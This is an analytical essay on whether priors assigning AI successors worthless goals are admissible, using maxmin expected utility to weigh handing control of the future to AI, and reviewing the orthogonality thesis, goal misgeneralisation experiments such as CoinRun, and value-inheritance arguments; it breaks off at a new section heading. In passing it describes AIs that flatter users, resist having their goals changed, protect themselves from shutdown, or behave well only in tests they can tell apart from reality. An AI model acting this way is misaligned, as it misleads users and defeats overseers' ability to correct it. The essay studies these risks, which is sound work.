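# Orthogonality and whether priors on worthless AI successor goals are admissible

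## How the worst admissible prior decides a handover to AI

If AI systems come to exceed humans in most abilities, people may have to choose between keeping control of the long-run future and handing it over. A successor is an AI system, or a population of them, that takes over this control. According to *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026), ideas in favour of AI succeeding humanity have gained momentum in recent years. Some supporters explicitly oppose any human suffering or destruction. In a more extreme case, someone tried in 2015 to found a religion, Way of the Future, around the worship of an AI godhead. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which breaks speakers' arguments about AI risk into chains of reasoning, lists whether AI is humanity's protector or its successor among the points in dispute. Four of the speakers argued that AI would carry life beyond Earth.

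Whether a handover would turn out well depends largely on what the successor would pursue. An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake. It pursues an instrumental goal only as a means to another goal, as when it protects its own existence because it could not finish its work after a shutdown. A worthless goal is a final goal whose fulfilment would leave the future with no value, or almost none, by the standard of the person deciding on the handover. In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) imagines an AI that cares only about counting the sand on the island of Boracay, calculating more digits of pi, or making as many paperclips as it can. Most people would call these goals worthless. Other cases are less clear because people disagree about what makes a future valuable.

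### From one prior to a set of them

Nobody has yet observed a successor, so anyone weighing a handover has to work with probabilities. A prior is the probability distribution a person holds over hypotheses before seeing the evidence, and here the hypotheses are about what successors will pursue. In textbook decision theory, each person has exactly one prior. The person multiplies the value of each outcome by its probability, adds up the results to get an expected value for each option, and takes the option with the highest.

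Giving a single probability can imply more knowledge than anyone has. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares two coins. A person has watched a hundred tosses of a fair coin, about half of them heads, and has seen no tosses of a second coin, which could have any bias. Symmetry suggests a probability of one half for heads on both coins, but only the first estimate has evidence behind it. Decision theorists use "risk" for cases where the probabilities are available and "ambiguity" for cases where they are missing or only partly available. Uncertainty about a future successor's goals looks much more like uncertainty about the second coin.

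One response to ambiguity is to use a credal set, which is the set of priors a decision-maker works with when no single prior is justified. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares it to a committee whose members each hold one precise opinion and together represent what the person believes. Someone who uses a credal set isn't necessarily confused. The encyclopedia's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities* quotes the philosopher Isaac Levi, who held that a person can refuse to name a number out of "a very clear and cool judgement" that any number would be arbitrary.

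An admissible prior is one that belongs in the credal set, meaning that a reasonable person could start from it. Levi (1999), in *Imprecise and Indeterminate Probabilities*, uses "permissible" for much the same idea, and says that a person should count as permissible every distribution they have not been able to rule out. The term "admissible" can confuse newcomers because decision theorists also use it in a different sense, for options that a rule allows someone to choose.

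### Maxmin expected utility

A credal set does not by itself determine which option to choose, since different options may have the highest expected value under different priors in the set. The maxmin expected utility rule selects the option whose lowest expected value across the set is highest.

*Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior* (Gilboa and Schmeidler, 1986) motivates the rule with an experiment that Daniel Ellsberg proposed in 1961. Urn A holds 50 black balls and 50 red ones. Urn B also holds 100 balls, each black or red, but the subject is told nothing about the proportions. A winning bet pays $100. The typical subject does not mind which colour to bet on, but would rather bet on urn A than on urn B. No single prior can produce this pattern. Someone who prefers urn A for either colour must think that black and red are each less than 50 per cent likely in urn B, yet the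 two probabilities have to add up to 100 per cent.

A set of priors produces it easily. Suppose the subject allows for any chance of black in urn B between 30 and 70 per cent. A bet on urn B, on either colour, then has an expected payoff of $30 at worst, while a bet on urn A has an expected payoff of $50 and no uncertainty about that figure. As a formula, the value of an option f is

J(f) = min { ∫ u(f) dP : P ∈ C }

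where u(f) is the value of what the option brings about in each possible state of the world, P is a prior, the integral is the expected value of the option under that prior, and C is the credal set. The set has to be closed and convex, which means that it contains its own boundary and that any weighted average of two members is also a member.

In the 1989 journal version, Gilboa and Schmeidler proved that a person's preferences fit this formula exactly when they obey a short list of axioms. Most are familiar from expected utility theory, but two are less so. Certainty-independence requires that a person who prefers f to g should still prefer it after mixing both, in the same proportion, with the same sure outcome. Uncertainty aversion requires that someone who is indifferent between two options should like a mixture of them at least as much as either. This is plausible in the case of urn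 B, where a bet on black and a bet on red have equally unclear odds. A person who tosses a fair coin to choose the colour wins with probability one half whatever the urn contains, so the mixture is a hedge. The classical independence axiom, which covers mixtures with any option, rules out a preference for hedging, so maxmin drops it.

The person looks at the minimum because they have too little information to settle on one prior, dislike that kind of uncertainty, and want a floor that holds whichever prior in the set is right. A handover is an obvious place to want such a floor, because humans might be unable to take back control.

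### The handover in numbers

Suppose that keeping control is worth 60 on some scale of value, a successor with worthwhile goals is worth 100, and a successor with worthless goals is worth 0. These figures are only illustrative. Let g be the probability that the successor's goals are worthwhile. Handing over then has an expected value of

100 × g + 0 × (1 − g) = 100g

which beats 60 only if g exceeds 0.6. More generally, the threshold is the gap between keeping control and a worthless successor, divided by the gap between a worthwhile successor and a worthless one. Doubling all three values, or adding 10 to each, changes nothing. A person who rates the human future at 90 instead of 60 faces a threshold of 0.9.

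With a single prior, this settles the decision. If the credal set instead contains every g from 0.3 to 0.95, handing over is worth 30 under the least favourable prior and 95 under the most favourable. Keeping control is worth 60 under every prior (a simplification, since the human future is uncertain too). Maxmin ranks options by their worst case, so it favours keeping control, which is worth 60 at worst, over handing over, which is worth 30.

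The midpoint of the same range is g = 0.625, which gives an expected value of 62.5 and narrowly favors handing over. Weighting all the priors in the range equally gives the same result. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that anyone who averages priors this way and acts on the result is back to using one precise probability. If the evidence was too thin to justify a single value of g, it is hard to see what justifies equal weights.

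| Range of g in the credal set | Worst case for handing over | Value at the midpoint | Maxmin verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 to 0.95 | 30 | 62.5 | keep control |
| 0.3 to 0.99 | 30 | 64.5 | keep control |
| 0.55 to 0.95 | 55 | 75 | keep control |
| 0.65 to 0.95 | 65 | 80 | hand over |

Under maxmin the top of the range makes no difference, so good news about successors can change the decision only if it removes priors from the bottom. Raising the lower end from 0.3 to 0.55 nearly doubles the worst case but doesn't change the decision, while raising it to 0.65 reverses it. The decision therefore depends on whether any prior with g at or below 0.6 belongs in the set.

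### Other rules for the same set

Not everyone who uses a credal set accepts maxmin, and some alternative rules give a different answer from the same numbers. E-admissibility, which Levi defends, allows an option if it is best on at least one prior in the set. Maximality allows an option unless some single alternative beats it on every prior. When g runs from 0.3 to 0.95, both rules allow both options, because keeping control is better below 0.6 and handing over is better above it. Including a pessimistic prior in the set then makes keeping human control permissible but not compulsory.

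The two rules can give different results when there are more than two options. In *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons*, Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues consider a bet that pays 1 if an event happens, a bet that pays 1 if it does not, and a sure 0.4, where the probability of the event lies anywhere from 0.25 to 0.75. Maxmin selects the sure 0.4 because each bet has a worst-case expected value of 0.25. E-admissibility rules out the sure 0.4 because at least one of the bets is worth 0.5 or more on every prior, while maximality allows all three options.

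Levi would let a person use the worst case to break ties among the E-admissible options, and in the handover that again means keeping control. He insists that this is no "counsel of pessimism", because the person turns to the worst case only when their beliefs cannot narrow the options further and something has to settle the choice. A person can therefore keep control on maxmin grounds without believing that g is 0.3.

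A person who minimises regret makes the opposite choice and hands over, though only narrowly. *Regret-Based Budgeted Decision Rules Under Severe Uncertainty* (Nakharutai, Destercke and Troffaes, 2024) defines an option's regret as the most a person could expect to gain, on any prior in the set, by swapping it for another. Handing over has a regret of 30 (60 minus 30), and keeping control has a regret of 35 (95 minus 60).

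Another family of rules, named after the economist Leonid Hurwicz, takes a weighted average of the worst and best cases. With the range from 0.3 to 0.95, a person hands over if the weight on the worst case is below about 0.54 and keeps control if it is above. This makes it hard to infer a person's priors from a decision. *A Behavioral Characterization of Plausible Priors* (Siniscalchi, 2005) shows that the same preferences can fit maxmin with one set of priors and a Hurwicz rule with a larger set. For example, someone who values the handover at 30 might be using maxmin with a lowest g of 0.3, or might allow every g from 0 to 1 and put a weight of 0.7 on the worst case. Two people who disagree about a handover may therefore have the same beliefs about AI and differ only in how much ambiguity they will tolerate.

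Bradley's *How to Choose Among Choice Functions* illustrates a more awkward problem for maxmin with a coin that could have any bias. One bet pays £1 if the next toss lands heads, and another pays £1 only if the next ten tosses all land heads. The first bet is never worse and is usually much better, but both have a worst-case expectation of zero, so maxmin ranks them equally. Something similar could happen with two projects to build a successor, one careful and one reckless. If the credal set includes a prior on which both are certain to produce worthless goals, maxmin values both at 0 and ranks them equally. One repair is to first discard any option if another is at least as good on every prior and better on some. This does not change the choice between keeping control and handing over, because each option is better than the other on some priors.

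### What it means to admit worthless goals

The argument over handovers often runs together three concessions that have very different consequences under maxmin.

The orthogonality thesis is Bostrom's claim that an agent with more or less any level of intelligence could in principle have more or less any final goal, including a worthless one. In a footnote, Bostrom describes this as a claim about logical possibility, and adds that it does not imply that giving a superintelligence some arbitrary goal, or a goal that respects humans, would be easy in practice. The thesis does not determine g. Someone could fully accept it and set g at 0.99, just as someone can agree that a shuffled pack of cards might come out in perfect order without expecting it to.

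Giving worthless goals some probability goes further, but it is still not enough to rule out a handover. If they have a probability of 5 per cent, g is 0.95 and handing over is worth 95. Even if a person is unsure whether the probability is 5 or 35 per cent, handing over is worth 65 in the worst case, which is more than 60.

Admitting even one pessimistic prior is enough to stop maxmin from favouring the handover. A prior is pessimistic in this sense if it gives worthwhile goals too low a probability for handing over to beat keeping control. With these values, that means a g of 0.6 or less, or a probability of at least 40 per cent for worthless goals. An even split between worthwhile and worthless goals therefore counts as pessimistic, although few people would call it gloomy.

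So an opponent of the handover does not change the worst case just by showing that a brilliant paperclip-maker could exist. A supporter does not have to show that one is impossible, but does need grounds for ruling out every prior at or below 0.6, and people dispute what grounds would be enough.

The dispute over the low priors involves three arguments. Some people see little reason to exclude a low g if training can leave a system with more or less arbitrary final goals that happen to produce the behaviour its developers reward. Others point out that language models learn from human writing, and take the values these models display as evidence that successors would inherit something worthwhile. A third argument is that sufficiently intelligent agents would come to value curiosity and complexity whatever goals they started with. If that were right, a successor's original goals would matter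 much less, and the lower end of the range might rise above 0.6 even for someone who thinks training is haphazard.

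## The case for admitting priors on worthless goals

People who want low values of g in the credal set usually start with the orthogonality thesis. They use it to answer the hope that any AI clever enough to run the future would also see that filling it with paperclips is pointless. They then argue that the training methods developers actually use give us reason to expect strange goals.

### What Bostrom claims

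Bostrom uses "intelligence" in a fairly narrow sense, for skill at prediction, planning and finding means to an end. An agent can use that skill for any end. He therefore pictures intelligence and final goals as perpendicular axes of a graph on which almost every point stands for a possible agent.

He allows a few exceptions. A very unintelligent system might lack the memory for a complicated goal. A goal also has to connect with an agent's decision-making before it makes sense to say that the agent has it, and this takes some processing power. A mind that can modify itself and urgently wants to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long. These exceptions do little to help a supporter of the handover, since an agent can count grains of sand without much memory or any wish to be stupid.

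A more serious objection is that intelligence brings knowledge, and some knowledge might change what an agent wants. An AI that learned enough about suffering might come to believe that suffering is bad, and that belief might move it to act. This objection fails if the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume was right that beliefs cannot motivate action without some desire.

Bostrom does not want the thesis to depend on Hume, so he describes three ways it could hold even if some beliefs motivate on their own. An agent might have standing desires strong enough to override such beliefs. A paperclip-maker with such desires would feel some pull from the belief that suffering is bad and would make paperclips anyway. Another agent might become arbitrarily intelligent without acquiring the motivating beliefs. Or someone might build a system so alien that nothing in it corresponds to human beliefs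 and desires, so a theory about how human beliefs motivate would not apply to it.

A moral realist can argue that there are objective moral facts, and that anyone who fully grasps them is bound to act on them. Bostrom replies that grasping them might require some faculty besides intelligence as he defines it, and that an agent could plan flawlessly without that faculty. He borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who imagined a man who cares about his future pain except on future Tuesdays. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache on Wednesday. Parfit thought this irrational, and Bostrom takes no side, but such a man could still be a brilliant planner. The reply shows that an agent could have intelligence without moral insight, but not how often this would happen.

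### Why a strange goal need not be a handicap

If only crippled or confused minds could want paperclips, those minds would be unlikely to end up in charge of anything. The *Orthogonality Thesis* entry on Arbital, a website that explains ideas about AI alignment, therefore separates a weak form of the thesis from a strong one. Under the weak form, at least one possible design is a paperclip-maker. Under the strong form, the paperclip-maker also need not be twisted or inefficient, and building it involves no difficulty beyond that of making paperclips.

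The argument for the strong form starts with aliens who offer a million dollars for every paperclip. People would have no special trouble earning the money. They would estimate how many paperclips each plan would produce and look for one that would produce many. An agent that wants paperclips for their own sake can do the same calculations and act on the answer.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) calls for halting the race to superintelligence, make the same point with tiny titanium cubes. A person who has to sell cubes to feed a family does not stop because cubes are boring. In *Orthogonality*, part of the book's online supplement, they add that a cube-maker could get full marks in an ethics exam, knowing which action was best, and still choose the one that led to the most cubes.

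Such an agent would also have a reason to keep its goal. In Arbital's example, someone offers Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people. He refuses because he foresees the murders and judges them by his current values. A paperclip-maker would refuse a pill that would make it kind because it foresees fewer paperclips. Bostrom lists some exceptions. An agent might change a final goal to win the trust of trading partners, drop part of a goal that takes too many resources to store, or change its goals because it already wants to become, say, more compassionate. Only the last of these dependably leads to something humans would value, and it requires the agent to want that from the start.

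### From possible agents to ones humans could build

An agent might be possible in principle even if nobody could ever make it. Stuart Armstrong's *General Purpose Intelligence* tries to address this problem in three steps. Armstrong begins by conceding that the orthogonality thesis is false if taken literally. He excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence, and goals so complicated that they would cripple the agent, such as one that takes twenty years to check. His narrower thesis is that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any other final goal.

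The first step is to argue that a real agent could have any goal G. Armstrong starts from AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent that pursues whatever reward signal it is given. No computer could run AIXI, so he imagines an AIXI-like agent trying to design a real-world AI with goal G. If the design would work, a real agent with that goal can exist, even though its designer cannot. Anyone who disagrees has to believe that, for some G, the attempt would fail, and that a highly motivated human society would also fail, given a million years and enormous resources.

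Armstrong next considers AIs of about human ability. Human motives range from those of saints to those of serial killers, and he thinks that people who could build a human-level AI could give it any motive that some human has had. Instrumental goals widen the range, since a person with a gun to their head will work hard at almost anything. A designer could combine the threatened planner and the gunman in one program, which would pursue whatever the gunman half could measure.

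Armstrong considers the thesis most vulnerable at the third step, which concerns superhuman AI. Some process, perhaps repeated self-improvement, would produce a superintelligence, and that process might not be able to reach every goal. He distinguishes incompleteness, the claim that large categories of goals are out of reach, from convergence, the stronger claim that every superintelligence humans design ends up with one of a small set of goals.

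For convergence to be true, designers who wanted a different goal would have to fail every time, even if they knew about it and tried to prevent it. Armstrong also describes connecting an "oracle", a superintelligence that only answers questions, to a human-level AI with goal G. The AI would ask the oracle what each action would lead to and pick the best one for G, so the pair would amount to a superintelligence with goal G. Anyone who believes in convergence has to explain why this would not work. Armstrong admits that his arguments are weaker against incompleteness.

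Armstrong is also careful not to overclaim. An earlier draft of *General purpose intelligence*, which he posted on a forum, said humans could build human-level AIs "with any goal", but the published version says "an extremely broad spectrum of goals". It adds that the results do not "prove" the thesis for agents people could build, though they make it more likely. He meant the draft to make people argue for the view that a smart enough AI would work out the right morality, which they had often just assumed. He seems to me to have succeeded in substance, because that view now needs an argument.

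Most developers, however, will not be trying to give a successor a worthless goal. Armstrong expects them to aim at a narrow target in the space of goals, and for them he treats the thesis mainly as a warning that intelligence won't correct their mistakes. Justifying a low g therefore requires a further reason to think that well-meaning developers would miss their target. Armstrong touches on this when he asks why anyone should expect designers who fail to get the goal they want to end up in a small range of goals rather than a large one.

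### Goals that nobody chose

Yudkowsky and Soares offer such a reason. Developers train a modern AI rather than writing out its goals. They start with a neural network, which contains billions of adjustable numbers, and use gradient descent to repeatedly nudge each number in whichever direction improves a score. The score depends on what the network does, so two internal goals that lead to the same behaviour in training get the same score.

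*Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, another part of the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the example of an AI that developers train to be helpful. Both "do what's genuinely helpful" and "do what makes the human say you're being helpful" fit the training data. Yudkowsky and Soares expect gradient descent to settle on whatever mechanism most easily produces the rewarded behaviour. They think this has already happened with chatbots that flatter their users, even users at risk of psychosis.

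The difference between two such goals may hardly matter until the AI becomes more capable or its circumstances change. Yudkowsky and Soares compare training with evolution. Natural selection favoured animals that passed on their genes, but it did not produce animals that wanted to do so. Squirrels hoard nuts because they have an urge to, and they probably have no idea that winter is the reason. A squirrel that planned for winter would need a much more sophisticated brain, and its ancestors had to survive many winters before that brain could evolve.

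Human tastes have a similar history. Sweetness was once a good sign of nutritious food, and evolution could link pleasure to sweetness more easily than to an abstract idea of nutrition. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Soares describes how a small difference between what humans pursued and what kept them healthy became a big one once they had the technology to make junk food like Oreos and Doritos. Human tastes are also oddly specific. In *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies*, he notes that people like ice cream frozen but not melted, which nobody would guess from knowing that evolution selects for reproduction.

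By analogy, a trained AI would want things that correlated with reward during training, in forms that would be hard to predict. *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, also from the supplement, describes a hypothetical AI with 200 separate wants. One is for a kind of symmetry that humans would not recognise, and another is for code that uses memory elegantly, left over from when such code helped with something else. Yudkowsky and Soares think a future built around such wants would be pointless by human standards, and that human extinction would be a side effect.

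Critics have attacked the comparison with evolution. *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* summarises a reply by the researcher Quintin Pope. Evolution had no chance to penalise a taste for ice cream, because there was none in the ancestral environment, whereas developers can penalise an AI for behaviour they don't want. AI systems are also exposed to human values directly during training. *Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* instead proposes a comparison with breeders who select for a particular trait.

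In *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, Yudkowsky and Soares agree that gradient descent differs from natural selection, but they think the differences make things worse. The instructions for a human had to fit into about 750 megabytes of DNA, so evolution strongly favoured simple solutions. The simplest way to make a creature that looked like a good friend was often to make one that really was. Gradient descent adjusts billions or trillions of numbers directly and has room for a vast collection of separate conversational patterns, so it has less need for that shortcut.

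This is a plausible story about what gradient descent might do, but evolution has produced only one species that can build AI, and one case isn't enough to estimate how often an optimiser misses its target. In experiments, researchers can at least vary the training and count the results.

### CoinRun

In one of the earliest experiments, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021, *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*) trained an agent on CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and collects a coin. The agent earned 10 points for collecting the coin and none for anything else. During training, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. The agent trained on 100,000 computer-generated levels for 200 million time steps.

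Langosco and colleagues then put the coin in random places. The agent still dodged enemies and obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. They call this goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its abilities in a new setting but uses them for the wrong goal. This is more worrying than an agent that loses its abilities in the new setting.

"Run to the right" and "run to the wall" would both explain this behaviour, so the researchers made the end wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times, and every time it passed through and kept moving right. But the critic, which estimates how promising a situation is, gave its highest values to positions just before the wall, so it had learned a different substitute for the coin than the part of the system that chose the agent's actions.

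In another game, the agent earned points for opening chests with keys, which were scarce in training. When the researchers made keys plentiful, the agent went out of its way to collect ones it had no use for, as if collecting them had become a goal in itself. In a third game, an agent that had learned to reach a yellow line had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem, and it chose the gem in 89 per cent of 102 trials.

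The CoinRun failure was fairly easy to reduce. Placing the coin randomly in just 2 per cent of training levels greatly improved the results. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the original failure and found that scattering the coins over the rightmost 20 per cent of each training level was enough to make the agent go for coins anywhere in the level.

### What later work adds

Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) tested a standard agent on 50,000 *CoinRun* levels with randomly placed coins. It got the coin in 59.13 per cent of them, while a crude program that only moved or jumped to the right got it in 55.50 per cent. In their own method, the agent saw the new levels without any rewards and produced two guesses about its goal. A human then picked the right one, and after further training the agent got the coin in 71.70 per cent of levels.

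Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, worked out when a wrong goal can survive training. Let α be the share of training levels in which the right goal and the wrong one call for different behaviour, and let scores run from 0 to 1. An agent that pursues the wrong goal perfectly loses nothing on the other levels and at most 1 on these, so its average loss is at most α. If training accepts any agent within ε of the best possible average, the wrong goal can survive whenever

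α ≤ ε

With ε at 0.02, for instance, an agent with the wrong goal can pass if only 1 per cent of levels would expose it. The theorem proves that this is possible, and it also happened in the experiments, where standard training failed until levels that exposed the wrong goal made up about 10 per cent of the total in two of the games and about 1 per cent in the third. A method that seeks out the levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible score did better, though it sometimes failed too.

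These remedies work only if developers can train the AI on situations in which the goals lead to different behaviour, and can reward the right behaviour there. For a handover, the situation that matters most is one in which the AI really controls the future, and developers cannot safely include that in training. They can simulate it, but a capable system might notice the difference.

Better feedback would not remove the problem entirely. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) considers an AI that answers questions about things its developers cannot observe. The AI can earn full marks in training either by honestly reporting what it believes or by giving whatever answer the developers would accept. The paper proves that no training method based only on feedback about behaviour is certain to produce an honest AI, even if the feedback contains no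 mistakes. The theorem does not rule out a method that produces honest AIs 99 times in 100.

Other evidence suggests that the goals training produces are not random. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to find coloured shapes in mazes, some with one target and some with two in succession. They then gave each agent choices between 276 pairs of objects. In 89.73 per cent of the pairs held back for testing, simple scores for each object correctly predicted which one an agent would choose more often. The agents had formed fairly consistent preferences that training did not require, but these preferences followed patterns. Shape usually mattered more than colour, and values from the first stage of training persisted after the second. Brown and Young could predict much of this from the training history.

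"Arbitrary" is too strong a word for the goals in these experiments, since the CoinRun agent went to where the coin used to be and the maze agents chose objects that resembled their targets. All of these agents were tiny systems in simple games. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still uses the coin experiment to illustrate goal misgeneralisation. The experiment is good evidence that an agent can do well in training but learn an unintended goal. It provides little evidence about whether a successor's unintended goals would be worthless.

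### The inference

Under the look-alike hypothesis, a system's final goals are worthless but predict the same behaviour in present tests as worthwhile ones. The following case for a low g uses this term.

1. An agent of more or less any intelligence could have a worthless final goal.
2. Humans could build such an agent, and its intelligence would not lead it to change the goal.
3. Training selects behaviour, and both worthwhile and worthless goals can produce the behaviour it selects.
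4. Good behaviour in training and present tests therefore does not refute the look-alike hypothesis.
5. Nothing else known today forces a reasonable person to give worthless goals a probability below 40 per cent.
6. A prior is admissible if nobody has adequate grounds to rule it out.
7. Therefore, some pessimistic prior is admissible.

Only the fifth premise needs more than the possibility of worthless goals, since the first four are compatible with a g of 0.99. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* accuses writers on AI risk of moving without justification from the claim that an intelligent AI could lack good motives to the claim that it probably will. Yudkowsky and Soares avoid this mistake in *Orthogonality*, where they state that the thesis has no bearing on how hard it is to instil a particular goal. They rely on the argument about training to establish that difficulty. Others support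 the fifth premise by counting possible goals, most of which are worthless.

Let m be the probability that training leaves a successor with an unintended goal, and w the probability that an unintended goal is worthless. If the intended goal is worthwhile, the probability of a worthless goal is m × w. With m at 0.5, w must be at least 0.8 to reach the 40 per cent the premise requires. If w is also 0.5, the probability is only 25 per cent, g is 0.75, and handing over is worth 75, while keeping control is worth 60.

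A person who is unsure about both numbers might allow m to range from 0.2 to 0.7 and w from 0.3 to 0.9. The probability of a worthless goal then ranges from 6 to 63 per cent. In the worst case, g is 0.37 and handing over is worth 37, so maxmin favours keeping control. Maxmin would favour handing over only if new evidence lowered the top of the range for m below about 0.44, the top for w below about 0.57, or both by smaller amounts. Experiments like CoinRun mostly inform estimates of m. Estimates of w depend much more on what the decision-maker would count as a worthwhile future.

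## The case that successors will inherit or discover worthwhile goals

People who want to exclude low values of g from the credal set have to explain why a successor would end up with worthwhile goals even if its developers made mistakes. Some expect AIs that learn from human writing to absorb human values. Others expect a sufficiently intelligent AI to work out for itself what is worth pursuing.

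If such an argument shows that a successor could not possibly have worthless goals, then g is 1 and every pessimistic prior is ruled out. If it shows only that worthless goals are improbable, the pessimistic priors are ruled out when there are good grounds for putting that probability below 40 per cent. Showing that careful developers could avoid worthless goals does not by itself rule out any of these priors, because nobody knows how careful the developers will be.

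### Inheritance from human data

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom accepts that people might be able to predict a superintelligence's goals from its design, if its designers were able to give it the goal they wanted, or from what it inherited. His example of inheritance is a software copy of a human brain, which might keep the person's motives even after enhancement to superintelligence. He adds that the copying or the enhancement could easily corrupt those motives.

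Developers first pretrain a language model by adjusting a network until it is good at predicting the next word in an enormous collection of mostly human writing. That writing is full of ideas about what is fair, beautiful, cruel or dull, and a network that had not learned them would predict it badly. Supporters of the inheritance argument expect a model's preferences to form largely from these ideas. If they are right, even an AI with unintended values would want something fairly close to what people want, and the paperclip-maker would be a poor guide to the AIs that people actually build.

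If this is right, worthless goals are improbable, because human data lowers w, the probability that an unintended goal is worthless. The person in the earlier example lets m, the probability of an unintended goal, range from 0.2 to 0.7, and w from 0.3 to 0.9, so handing over is worth 37 in the worst case. If human data justified capping w at 0.5, the probability of a worthless goal would be at most 0.7 × 0.5, or 35 per cent. Handing over would then be worth at least 65, and maxmin would favour it. A cap of 0.6 would not be enough, since handing over would be worth only 58 in the worst case.

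The main reply is that a model can have human concepts without human preferences, just as a successful fraudster understands trust but exploits it. Supporters of inheritance can accept this and still argue that human concepts make humanlike preferences more likely. However, a goal's human origin does not guarantee that it is worthwhile. Optimists tend to compare AIs to children, but critics point out that people also create companies. An automated company that filled the universe with whatever maximised its profits would, in a sense, have inherited a human goal.

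After pretraining, developers also use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. The model's own attempts become its training data, so a habit that appears early by chance can reinforce itself. Someone who works on models at OpenAI has said that changing the random seed at this stage, with the same data, gives a slightly different personality. That is a much smaller change than acquiring a goal like maximizing paperclips. Still, the more of a successor's training consists of reinforcement learning, the less anyone can infer about its goals from its pretraining data.

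### Similar representations

Yudkowsky once suggested that two AI designs might have less in common than a person has with a petunia. Some who expect successors to inherit worthwhile goals reply that, in practice, networks that learn about the same world turn out alike, so the vast range of possible alien minds seems less relevant.

A network turns each input into a long list of numbers, its representation of that input. Researchers can't directly compare the numbers in two networks, but they can check whether both networks treat the same inputs as similar. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that as networks become more capable, their representations converge on a shared model of reality, even when one network learns from images and another from text. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence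 overwhelming, but adds that researchers disagree on what the representations are converging to.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) show in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that larger networks can look more alike by chance. One common score, centred kernel alignment (CKA), compares the overall pattern of similarities across all the inputs and runs from 0 to 1. Two unrelated networks still score above 0, at a level that grows roughly in line with d/n, where d is the length of the list of numbers a network produces for each input and n is the number of inputs. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Deeper networks have more chances of a high score by luck, because two 30-layer networks allow 900 comparisons and two 80-layer networks allow 6,400.

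To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues measured how much similarity to expect by chance by shuffling one network's representations so they no longer matched the right inputs, then repeating the whole comparison. After the correction, the convergence in overall scores like CKA largely disappeared. The networks' representations still tended to match in which inputs were closest to each other, but not in how far apart they were. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, dispute part of this result. They found that the trend can vanish because of how the correction treats the best match across layers, and they regard overall convergence as an open question.

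Even complete convergence would allow different goals. Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, compared 16 language models on 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and truthfulness. They divided each model at the first layer where a simple classifier could predict, better than chance, whether the model would answer correctly. The average similarity between models, measured by CKA, was 0.875 before that point and 0.274 after it. The models seemed to encode problems in similar ways and then process them differently.

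Much of the similarity behind the higher figure may come from the way people build these networks. In a separate check, untrained networks full of random numbers scored 0.864 against each other, while trained ones scored only 0.612. Size is less likely to explain the drop, because a model's early and late layers usually have the same width. Supporters of the similarity argument already concede that models could share a picture of the world and attach different goals to it, and Usama and Chang's result fits this, although they did not measure values. Similar representations make it less likely that successors would understand the world in an alien way, but they do little to lower w.

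### Whether intelligence needs values

Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, goes further and denies that the orthogonality thesis applies to language models at all. His argument begins with animal evolution. An animal that had to eat a berry to find out whether it was poisonous might die, so evolution gave animals a dislike of bitter tastes, which keeps them from eating many poisons. Many such shortcuts direct an animal's attention to what matters for its survival. Evolved intelligence is therefore "value-laden", meaning that an animal's values shape its picture of the world as it forms.

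Heylighen thinks that any intelligence in the real world needs something similar. A chess game with 30 options at each of 60 turns could go in 30⁶⁰, or about 4 × 10⁸⁸, ways. A 500-word answer drawn from a 10,000-word vocabulary has 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible versions. No computer could check them all against a goal. A language model avoids the problem by choosing among plausible next words, and it learned what is plausible from writers whose values shaped what they wrote. Heylighen says there is zero probability that a model asked to design the most productive paperclip factory it can will suggest humans as a raw material.

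Heylighen himself explains that the biological part of this argument does not carry over directly to trained systems. Nobody selected language models for their ability to survive, so he thinks they have no drives of their own, only preferences they acquired from text and feedback. They do need some way to pick out what is relevant, but this does not have to involve human values. AlphaZero, a program that learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself, faced too many possible games to check them all. It learned which moves deserved attention without studying any human games, and its only goal was to win. AlphaZero shows that a learned sense of relevance can serve a very narrow goal, though it does not refute Heylighen, because board games are much simpler than the world.

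Human writing also contains villains, so a model has to learn how people with terrible values think. If it could not plausibly continue a poisoner's diary, it would be a worse predictor. Heylighen accepts that the values a model displays depend on the context.

A bigger problem with applying this argument to successors is that Heylighen is describing a tool. He says language models pursue only the goals that users give them, which is one reason he dismisses fears of a takeover. A successor would have lasting control and no user to answer to, so it would need goals of its own. Heylighen warns that a model forced to maximise a single measure would look for loopholes, though he thinks it would be too inflexible to seize power. In a handover it wouldn't have to, because people would give it the power. His argument supports a conclusion close to "impossible" for a chatbot that answers a request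 about paperclips, but "improbable" at most for a successor, and only if the successor still chooses its actions largely by what human writers would find plausible.

### Discovering what is worth pursuing

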